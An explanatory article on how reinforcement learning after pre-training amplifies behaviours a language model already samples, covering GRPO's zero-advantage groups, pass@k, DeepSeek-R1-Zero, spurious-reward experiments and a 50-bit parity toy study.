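# Reinforcement learning after pre-training: when it brings out abilities a model already has, and when it cannot get started

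## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and why a group of failures teaches nothing

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by trial and error. The program tries something, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it as a second stage of training, after the model has learned to predict text. On problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, this stage can raise accuracy very quickly, and the model's answers often grow longer at the same time. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early prominent models trained this way. The same procedure can also run to completion and leave the model unchanged. The outcome depends largely on what the model already produces, at least occasionally, before it receives its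 first reward.

### From predicting text to producing answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Pre-training shapes these probabilities through next-token prediction: for each token in a very large body of text, training lowers the loss

$$-\ln \pi(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}),$$

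where $\pi$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is small when that probability was high. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues with the same loss on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically questions with good answers attached. Along the way developers save the model's state at intervals. Each saved state is a checkpoint, and a different kind of training can start from any of them. The base model, in what follows, is the model as it stands just before reinforcement learning begins, whatever training came earlier.

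A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a decoding method uses those probabilities to choose the tokens of an answer. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every position, so the same question always gets the same reply. Sampling, which reinforcement learning uses, draws each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. The same model can look very different under the two methods. Suppose that after some question a model puts 70% on a first token that opens a short guess and 30% on one that opens a worked solution. It will guess every time under greedy decoding, but under sampling it will write a worked solution in about three attempts out of ten.

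### Sampling, scoring and adjusting

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, as a guess-and-check procedure. The model generates one or more attempts at a problem, a reward function scores them, and training applies the next-token loss to each attempt, weighted by its score. Much of the pre-training method therefore carries over, but the model now trains on its own text.

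The basic version is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Write $x$ for the problem, $y$ for a complete attempt and $r(x,y)$ for its reward. The quantity to raise is the average reward, $J=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\ln\pi$, the gradient of $J$ (the direction in which to move the model's parameters) is itself an average over the model's own attempts:

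$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

The term $\nabla\ln\pi(y\mid x)$ points in the direction that makes attempt $y$ more likely. The trainer samples a handful of attempts, multiplies each one's direction by its reward, and takes a small step along the average. This is called a policy gradient method. An attempt with reward 1 pushes its own probability up, and an attempt with reward 0 adds nothing to the sum. A right answer that the model never samples does not appear in the calculation.

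A still simpler method trains only on the correct attempts. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning and an answer for every question in a dataset, fine-tuned on the texts that ended in the right answer, and repeated the round, using the improved model to write the new texts. They showed that this approximates a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is only approximate because STaR decodes greedily instead of sampling and takes several training steps on the same batch. Each round of fine-tuning restarts from the original pre-trained model to avoid overfitting. The aim is to bootstrap, turning a few early successes into more by training on them.

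Zelikman and colleagues found that this loop stopped improving the model once it solved no new problems, because failed problems gave it nothing to train on. They then showed the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and fine-tuned it on the reasoning with the hint removed. On addition, where the starting model got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, STaR reached 89.5% overall after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written steps. The hint lets the model succeed on a problem it had failed, which most reinforcement learning runs have no way of doing.

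Most practical methods refine REINFORCE by subtracting a baseline from the reward. The baseline is roughly the expected score on that problem, and the difference is called the advantage. An attempt then becomes more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse. Subtracting a baseline makes the updates much less noisy. It leaves the average update unchanged because the probabilities of all possible attempts always sum to 1, so the extra terms cancel.

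### Eight attempts at one problem

An older and widely used method, PPO, estimates the baseline with a second neural network, often about as large as the model in training. Researchers at DeepSeek removed that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Their trainer samples a group of attempts at the same problem and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. In its plainest form the advantage of attempt $i$ is

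$$A_i = r_i - \bar r .$$

In a group of eight attempts with one right and seven wrong, the mean reward is $1/8 = 0.125$. The right attempt has an advantage of $1 - 0.125 = +0.875$, and each wrong one has $0 - 0.125 = -0.125$. The advantages sum to zero, as they always do. The update raises the probability of the one success and lowers that of the seven failures. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) stress in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. If one clever step in the middle produced the success, the filler around it gets equal credit.

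If all eight attempts fail, the mean reward is 0, every advantage is $0-0=0$, and the reward produces no update. If all eight succeed, the mean is 1, every advantage is $1-1=0$, and the reward again produces no update. Eight successes mean that the model can already do the problem, so the missing update matters more after eight failures, when the model can do the problem rarely or not at all and we want it to learn. Like GRPO, STaR and REINFORCE without a baseline would learn nothing from eight failures, because STaR would have no correct text to fine-tune on and REINFORCE would multiply all eight directions by zero.

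GRPO as *DeepSeekMath* defines it also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they differ. For one success in eight, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}/8\approx 0.33$, and the advantages are about +2.65 and −0.38. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update equals the standard deviation times the difference between the average right attempt and the average wrong one. The standard deviation is largest, at 0.5, when the group is evenly split, so a lone success in eight still gets about two thirds of the maximum weight.

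Researchers disagree about whether to divide. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats the division as a source of bias, because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems, and drops it in a variant called Dr. GRPO. The extra weight may help when successes are rare. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 problems, each reduced to a single adjustable probability, and the hardest quarter reached a mean solve rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. The simulation involved no language model, so it shows little beyond the arithmetic. Neither choice helps when all the rewards in a group are equal, because any baseline computed from the group itself then gives zero advantage, as *Selective Rollout* (2026) notes.

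If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is all right or all wrong with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's programming model Codex on 164 hand-written problems and gave its success rate on three of them. If someone had trained that model with groups of eight attempts, the chances of a group being all right or all wrong on these three problems would have been as follows.

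| Programming problem | One attempt succeeds | All eight right | All eight wrong | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 0.9 | 43% | under 0.1% | 57% |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | under 0.1% | 23% | 77% |
| Undo a rotation of letters in groups of three | 0.005 | under 0.1% | 96% | 4% |

A larger group is more likely to contain a success, but the average number of attempts needed for each success stays the same. On the hardest of these problems, one group of 64 attempts has a 27% chance of containing at least one success, and so do eight groups of eight taken together.

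Unanimous groups are common. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Llama-3.1-8B's solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would yield no update. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports measured rates of 28% to 45% in training runs on models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Across 245 runs, those with a higher rate early in training tended to finish with lower accuracy. This correlation doesn't show that unanimous groups lower accuracy, because a weak model on hard problems will both produce more of them and finish lower.

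Engineers have ways to reduce this waste. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones, which saves computation on updates but doesn't help with a problem the model always fails. A method from He and colleagues instead includes invented reward values in a unanimous group's average. In an all-wrong group, the eight real attempts then fall below the average, so training makes all of them less likely. They report accuracy gains of 4 to 6 percentage points over GRPO, but the update is biased. A group of failures therefore teaches nothing only under methods that compare its attempts solely with one another. A baseline calculated over many problems can also penalise failures. But making eight wrong answers less likely frees probability for everything else the model might write, without singling out the right answer.

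### Credit for part of a success

All of this assumes an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result and is usually 1 or 0. Outcome rewards take little effort to compute and are hard to dispute where a checker exists. But because they don't measure how the model reached its answer, a blind guess on a multiple-choice question with five options gets full reward one time in five.

A partial-credit reward also gives credit for progress. It might measure how close a text comes to a target, or score individual reasoning steps, in which case researchers call it a process reward. Suppose a problem has five steps and the reward is 0.2 for each correct one. Eight attempts all miss the final answer, but one gets three steps right and the other seven get one right each. The first attempt's reward is 0.6 and the others' are 0.2 each, so the mean is 0.25 and the advantages are +0.35 and −0.05.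 An outcome reward would have been zero for all eight. *TRCA* (2026), which describes a training method for models that carry out long tasks, also observes that final outcomes cannot rank the attempts in an all-failure group, but signals from the steps may.

Some schemes derive those signals from success rates, valuing each step by how often attempts continued from that point reach the right answer. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, point out that if no continuation succeeds, every step also gets a value of zero.

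### Abilities that a single answer does not show

The standard measure of what a model can do with repeated tries is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and have a known success rate $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. On the Codex problem with $p=0.005$, pass@1 is 0.5% and pass@100 is $1-0.995^{100}$, or about 39%. Across all 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples per problem.

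In a real test nobody knows $p$, and plugging an estimate into that formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues therefore draw $n$ samples, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of $k$ among them includes a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If 2 of 10 samples are correct, pass@3 is $1-56/120\approx 0.53$. Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since varied attempts help when only one has to be right. Researchers disagree about what pass@k at large $k$ reveals about where an ability came from, but it is a straightforward description of what sampling can find.

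A latent capability here means a behaviour that the base model produces only rarely when sampled, such as the program that Codex writes once in 200 attempts. The term describes how often the behaviour appears and does not imply hidden understanding. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) connects latent capabilities to the old problem of exploration in reinforcement learning, because training can reinforce only what it samples, and a behaviour with a negligible starting probability may never receive a reward.

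A finite number of samples cannot distinguish a very low success rate from zero. The function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite text has some chance of appearing. The exception is when sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens that the text needs. A model with a true success rate of 1% will fail 64 times in a row more than half the time, and even a rate of 4.5% is compatible with such a streak at the usual 95% level of confidence. In Bay and Yearick's data, Llama-3.1-8B failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems. They count those problems as silent at any group size, which would be correct if the true success rate were zero, but the model could probably solve some of them with more attempts.

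A nonzero probability of success can still be too low to be useful. If one attempt in a million succeeds and a run makes 100,000 attempts, the run has about a 10% chance of producing even one success. One success may not be enough either. The experiments in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examine how many mixed groups a run needs.

The argument so far shows only that training with outcome rewards needs successes to start from. It does not show how often the base model must succeed for training to start working, what in its earlier training produces those rare successes, or why a few of them can change its usual answer within a handful of steps. It also does not explain why a run stays stuck, or whether easier problems, partial credit or a different starting checkpoint can get it to improve.

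## DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and two small models given the same training

The run that made this effect famous started from a model trained only to predict text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, built from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* later that year, describes the training. The researchers deliberately left out supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that reasoning patterns written by people would limit what the model tried.

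The training method was GRPO. At each step, the trainer sampled 16 attempts at each of 32 questions and scored all 512 by fixed rules. Mathematics answers earned a reward for matching the known result, and programs earned one for passing a set of tests. Attempts earned a second reward, of equal weight, for keeping their reasoning between the required tags. A short template included an instruction to reason before answering, but no description of how to reason.

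Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% for a single attempt. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. If every attempt at every training question had succeeded at the base model's rate of 15.6%, all 16 attempts in a group would have failed only about 7% of the time. Questions vary in difficulty, so some groups did worse, but the run probably had enough successes.

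The answers also grew steadily longer, until the model spent hundreds to thousands of tokens on its reasoning. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped, presumably because some attempts had been hitting the limit before they reached an answer. The word "wait" also suddenly became more common during training. In one algebra problem, an intermediate version of the model broke off, wrote that it was having an "aha moment" and went back over its steps. Guo and colleagues took this as a sign that a model with the right incentives develops problem-solving strategies by itself.

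R1-Zero's output mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read, so DeepSeek built its main model, R1, by fine-tuning on a few thousand example conversations and then alternating reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition. Other groups soon repeated the R1-Zero recipe on small models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Later systems have scored higher. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, presents several corrected versions of GRPO as standard tools.

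### Reflection before any reward

The "aha moment" is weaker evidence than it looks. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that before any reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-V3-Base's answers to 500 competition problems already contained "Aha!", "Wait, I'm overthinking" and proposals to check the problem again. Nearly all the other base models in the comparison wrote such text too. R1-Zero wrote it more often, but its answers that included such reflection were not reliably more accurate than those that didn't.

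DeepSeek's own account suggests that the habit came from pre-training. The pre-training data consisted of web pages and e-books, with a large share of mathematics and code, and some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues write that the base model had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data", which let it produce plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to choose among. So although R1-Zero was given no worked examples during reinforcement learning, it had already seen a great many in pre-training. The run shows that a reward can make an existing habit much more common, but it can't show that the habit arose from the reward.

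### How a division by length makes wrong answers longer

Some of the growth in length may have nothing to do with reasoning. Besides the division by the standard deviation, GRPO as usually written contains a second division, by the number of tokens in the attempt. Leaving out the parts that limit the size of a step, the update for a group of $G$ attempts is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla\ln\pi(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t}),$$

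where $|y_i|$ is the length of attempt $i$ and $y_{i,t}$ is its token at position $t$. Each token therefore carries a weight of $A_i/|y_i|$. Take the group from before, with one success in eight and advantages of +0.875 and −0.125. A wrong attempt of 100 tokens gets a push of −0.00125 on each token, and a wrong attempt of 1,000 tokens only −0.000125. Rambling dilutes the penalty. Among right answers the same division favours the short ones, since a short success gets a larger push per token.

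*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which removes both divisions, on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Answers grew longer as the reward rose under both methods. They kept growing under GRPO after the reward had nearly stopped improving, but levelled off under Dr. GRPO, which also produced much shorter wrong answers with no loss of accuracy. Five popular open-source versions of PPO had the same bias because they also divided by length, although the PPO formula doesn't call for it. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reaches the same diagnosis from a different experiment, in which iterative fine-tuning on right and wrong attempts together produced longer outputs than fine-tuning on right attempts alone.

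It is uncertain how far this applies to R1-Zero. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a whole and does not divide by its length, and the early growth under Dr. GRPO suggests that length can rise without the bias. Tsilivis and colleagues later proved one way this can happen, in a much simpler task. Still, a rise in answer length is poor evidence of better reasoning unless the training formula is known.

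### Two models and one number game

R1-Zero was a single run from a single base model, so it could not show which properties of the base model mattered. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave the same training to two models of about three billion parameters each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained both models with PPO for 250 steps, with four attempts at each puzzle, a reward of 1 for a right answer and a bonus of 0.1 for the right format.

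Both models started with similar, low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, while Llama finished at about 30%. Both models produced some successful attempts for training to reinforce, so the difference must have come from what those attempts contained.

Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviours:

- verification, which means checking an intermediate result;
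- backtracking, which means abandoning an approach that has failed;
- subgoal setting, which means breaking the problem into manageable steps;
- backward chaining, which means working back from the target to the numbers available.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, counted each behaviour in the answers. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviours far more often than Llama-3.2-3B, and more often than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, in which backtracking was still rare. Qwen's accuracy jumped as verification and backtracking became more common. Late in training, it stopped including remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked.

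A correlation between two models is weak evidence, so the group ran an experiment. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions that displayed chosen behaviours, fine-tuned the models on sets of 1,000, and repeated the reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on examples with backtracking, Llama caught up with Qwen. When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification, while the other two faded. Extra length alone did not help. Llama stayed at about 30–35% after fine-tuning on empty reasoning or on placeholder tokens of matching length, and Qwen stopped using the behaviours after the empty examples.

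Most surprisingly, Llama did just as well after fine-tuning only on examples that ended in a wrong answer as it did after fine-tuning on correct ones. This makes sense if the fine-tuning taught it a way of searching and the reward later reinforced the searches that ended well. It also means that a base model can learn a particular behaviour from reward only if that behaviour occurs in some of its successes.

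Gandhi and colleagues go further and describe the four behaviours as necessary for this kind of improvement. Their design doesn't quite support that, because every set of behavioural examples included backtracking, so we can't tell whether verification or subgoals alone would have helped.

The examples also came from a stronger model and were about the game used in the test. To address this, the group sorted mathematical web pages by whether they contained the behaviours and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both sets in the same question-and-answer form. They then trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens from one set or the other before reinforcement learning. Llama matched Qwen when it had trained on the pages rich in the behaviours, but improved only a little when it had trained on the other set. Since the same model rewrote both sets, training on Qwen-written text can't by itself explain the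 difference.

Mathematical content in the pre-training data also matters, at least for ordinary mathematics problems. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that reinforcement learning barely improved Llama-3.2-3B on standard benchmarks, but improved it much more after additional pre-training on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. Gandhi and colleagues had found that the four behaviours were infrequent in that collection. Countdown requires search but very little knowledge, so the behaviours probably matter more there than on other tasks.

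### Training settles on one format

Neither company has published its pre-training data, so we can only guess where Qwen's habits came from. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pre-training their own models, of 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of data. Besides general mathematical text, a mixture could include worked problems from three datasets. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code, in two recognisably different styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. They then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and tracked which dataset's style each answer followed.

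A 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three sets at first mixed the styles. Within its first pass through the training questions, it had switched to writing almost entirely TinyGSM-style code, and its largest gain in accuracy came during that switch. This partly explains why scores can rise so fast. The model was already fairly accurate in that style, so training only had to make it use the style more often.

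A small calculation shows the pull. Suppose a model uses style B with probability $q$ and style A otherwise, and that the two succeed at fixed rates $b$ and $a$. The average reward is $J = qb + (1-q)a$. If a single adjustable score $z$ sets $q$ through the usual S-shaped function, then

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = q(1-q)(b-a).$$

The more accurate style always becomes more common, and does so fastest when the two styles are evenly mixed. When $q$ is near zero, it barely spreads, however accurate it is.

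Zhao and colleagues' results mostly matched this prediction. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the more accurate TinyGSM style, and it still switched to TinyGSM. But when they doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pre-training, a model with much the same starting mix settled on the less accurate style, and its overall accuracy fell. The model with 1 billion parameters was also an exception. It moved to ordinary language, which was its rarest style at the start and not its most accurate, yet it finished with higher accuracy than the smaller model. The calculation assumes fixed success rates, but in a real run the accuracy within each style changes during training. That may explain these exceptions, though the experiment does not isolate a cause.

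The switch reduced the variety of the model's answers. In the 150-million-parameter run with all three sets, pass@64 fell slightly towards the end while accuracy on single attempts rose. A stronger KL penalty, a term in the objective that penalizes differences from the starting model, preserved some answers in ordinary language and kept pass@64 steady, while accuracy on single attempts was about the same.

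A model whose pre-training contained only TinyGSM also improved, so the improvement did not come only from choosing a style. Training on GSM8K raised the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder competition problems, from 33.4% to 43.8% when the pre-training mixture included all three sets, but only from 4.8% to 9.6% when TinyGSM supplied the only worked problems. Single-attempt accuracy on recent AIME problems barely changed.

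### Scores that rise on random rewards

If training mainly amplifies what a model already does, the content of the reward might matter less than one would expect. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Spurious Rewards*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with about seven billion parameters, under a series of less and less sensible rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

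| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | Matching a common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting anything at all in the answer box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved under most of the rewards, but the Llama models and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed flat or got worse when the reward was unrelated to correctness.

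Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write solutions as Python code, which it could not run. Before training, 65% of its answers used code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training on any of the spurious rewards, the share using code was about 90% or more. This resembles the shift of style in *Echo Chamber*, but it can't account for the full gain. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised the score to 60.9%, whereas random rewards raised it to 70.8%.

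The starting score is also open to question. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that papers of this kind underestimate the model's performance before training, and that a claim of better reasoning should at least require beating ordinary prompting, which needs no training. Results in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* support their objection. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its standard template and 69.0% with no template. Much of the gain from random rewards could therefore be achieved by removing the template.

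Random rewards have a systematic effect, which is surprising. They are as likely to discourage an attempt as to encourage it, so the changes should cancel on average. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this effect to clipping, a safeguard that GRPO shares with PPO. Clipping stops encouraging a token once its probability has grown by a fixed factor during an update. If the factor is 1.2, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Likely tokens have more room to gain, so random rewards tend to strengthen whatever the model was already likely to produce.

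Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive bounds on the clipping effect and conclude that it gives no meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the outputs less varied, but that does not by itself make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen family. Some of their models were distilled, meaning they had already been trained on a stronger model's answers, and so may have had more ability for the training to amplify.

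Memorization is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5 had seen benchmark problems during pre-training, so random rewards only helped it recall stored answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers inside Qwen models that seem to produce this switch to recall. The results of Shao and colleagues on AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, fit this explanation. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on that test, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. If Llama gains too, memorization of one benchmark can't be the full explanation, but it probably inflates the MATH-500 figures. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing any new method on several model families, with a random reward as a control.

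### The range of prompts decides what noise does

All these runs used mathematics questions. In 2026, Clay and colleagues tested whether the gains depended partly on that choice. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 mathematics questions or 10,000 varied requests from real chat users. The mathematics questions reproduced the gains, but the chat requests brought almost no improvement on the MATH benchmark and lowered the score on AMC, another set of competition problems.

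Their explanation is based on entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When training repeats a few similar prompts, the model keeps producing the same likely answers, and random rewards keep strengthening them. Entropy stays low, and the model becomes more certain of what it would have written anyway. When the prompts are broad, random rewards go to all sorts of responses to all sorts of requests. With these prompts, Qwen's entropy jumped at the first step and stayed high.

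The danger is clearer in OLMo 3. When a fine-tuned version was trained with random rewards on 10,000 mixed prompts, its scores held steady for about 400 steps, then collapsed on school mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following together. With 100 mathematics prompts, the damage was mostly to mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%, while general knowledge fell from about 65% to 62% and instruction-following from about 79% to 77%.

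Clay and colleagues conclude that random rewards help only when the prompts are narrow and the model already has a strong tendency to answer them correctly. This resolves much of the earlier conflict, but two problems remain. The narrow and broad sets differ in subject, in number and in how often each prompt recurs, so the experiment can't show which difference matters most. Also, a model that gets 86% of school problems right already seems to have that tendency, yet its score collapsed. Perhaps the 100 training questions were harder than those in GSM8K, and the habits that the random rewards strengthened on them were more often wrong.

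## Predicting the parity of 50 bits

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao and colleagues traced their models' habits to known mixtures of training data, but some of the results had no clear cause. Tsilivis and colleagues chose a simpler task, for which one number describes the whole training mixture. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on it from scratch, then switched to reinforcement learning. They also proved that most of what they observed holds for a simplified model.

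### Fifty signs and their product

The input is a string of 50 bits, each randomly +1 or −1. Its parity is the product of all 50, which is +1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. For example, the parity of −1, +1, −1, −1, +1 is −1 because there are three −1s.

Training examples come in two forms. A short example gives the bits, then their parity, then a marker that ends the answer. A long example gives the bits and then the running product, one token at a time, until it reaches the parity. For the five bits above, the short answer is −1 and the long answer is −1, −1, +1, −1, −1. Write $x_1,\dots,x_d$ for the bits and $p$ for the share of long examples. The answer that follows the bits is then

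$$
\begin{cases}
x_1,\; x_1x_2,\; x_1x_2x_3,\;\dots,\; x_1x_2\cdots x_d,\; \text{stop} & \text{with probability } p,\\
x_1x_2\cdots x_d,\; \text{stop} & \text{with probability } 1-p.
\end{cases}
$$

Every example is correct, and both forms end in the same token. The mixture is a simplified model of the internet, where most pages that mention a hard result give only the result and a few include the derivation.

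The short form is very hard to learn from examples. Any rule that ignores even one bit is right exactly half the time, because that bit is equally likely to flip the parity or leave it unchanged. Gradient training relies on small improvements, but here accuracy doesn't improve until the rule uses every bit. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) describes an earlier proof of this difficulty for the case where the target is the parity of an unknown subset of the bits. The gradient is almost the same whichever subset it is, so it carries almost no information about the target. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) gives a related proof for any differentiable model that learns without intermediate steps from gradients averaged over a finite set of examples.

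These results apply to ordinary training, but the 2020 paper also constructs a special starting state from which small-batch training learns parities in reasonable time. The target here is also one fixed parity, the product of all the bits, and Tsilivis and colleagues state only as a belief that learning it takes exponential resources. They argue that models cannot learn the short form at 50 bits partly on theoretical grounds and partly because their own models never learned it.

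The long form is easy because each step combines at most two numbers. The model writes each token by multiplying the previous one by the next input bit. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a standard lower bound for a large class of learning methods, which states that finding which $k$ bits out of $d$ make up a parity takes on the order of $d^k$ queries. The number of queries therefore rises steeply with the number of bits a model must combine at once, which is never more than two in the long form.

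A model can't memorize the answers instead of learning the rule, because there are $2^{50}$ possible inputs, about 1.1 quadrillion. The longest pre-training runs used 12.8 million examples, roughly one for every 88 million inputs.

### A model that guesses by default

The main experiments used a small four-layer network with the GPT-2 design. Pre-training ran for up to 50,000 iterations, each on 256 fresh examples.

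With $p=0.75$, the model soon wrote out the running product every time and got every test question right. With $p$ at 0.25, 0.1 or 0.05, greedy decoding still produced a single token at the end of the run and was right about half the time, no better than chance.

Sampling gave a different picture. At temperature 1, the model wrote a long answer with probability $p$, the same share as in its training data, and those long answers were correct. The rest of the time it wrote one token, which was a coin toss. Its sampled accuracy was therefore

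$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot\tfrac12=\frac{1+p}{2},$$

or 62.5% for $p=0.25$. A quarter of that model's samples were perfect 50-step solutions, which makes this an unusually clean case of a latent capability.

A model trained on next-token prediction tends to reproduce the proportions in its data, a property known as calibration, because this minimizes the loss. Suppose a share $f$ of examples continue in one way and $1-f$ in another, and the model gives the first a probability $q$. The average loss is $-f\ln q-(1-f)\ln(1-q)$, which is smallest when $q=f$. The loss does not favor the form of answer that the model can do well. If 75% of the training answers are short, the loss is lowest when the model gives short answers a probability of 75%, however badly it fills them in.

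Pass@k would not have revealed any of this, because with only two possible answers, ten blind guesses include the right one 99.9% of the time. The evidence for the hidden ability was the length of the sampled answers and an accuracy a few points above 50%.

### Why the usual answer changes at one third

In experiments with 25 bits, Tsilivis and colleagues found that greedy decoding switched to long answers once they made up about one third of the data, although one might expect this to take more than half. They tested shares of long answers as close together as 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 and 0.35.

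The reason lies in the first two tokens. A long answer always begins with $x_1$. A short answer begins with the parity, which the model can't predict, so from the model's side it is $x_1$ half the time and $-x_1$ the other half. The probability of starting with $x_1$ is therefore

$$P(y_1=x_1)=p+\frac{1-p}{2}=\frac{1+p}{2},$$

where $y_1$ is the first token of the answer. This is above one half for any $p$ above zero, so greedy decoding always begins with $x_1$. At the second token the model either carries on with the running product or stops. Given that the first token was $x_1$, the probabilities are

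$$P(\text{continue}\mid y_1=x_1)=\frac{p}{(1+p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p},\qquad P(\text{stop}\mid y_1=x_1)=\frac{1-p}{1+p}.$$

Stopping is the likelier choice when $1-p>2p$, that is, when $p<1/3$.

Of 80 training answers at $p=0.25$, 20 are long and start with $x_1$. The other 60 are short, and to a model that can't compute the parity, about 30 of them seem to start with $x_1$ and 30 with $-x_1$. Of the 50 answers that start with $x_1$, 20 continue and 30 stop, so the greedy answer is $x_1$ followed by the stop marker. This is right when the other 49 bits multiply to +1, which is half the time. The threshold is below one half because the first token rules out half of the short answers.

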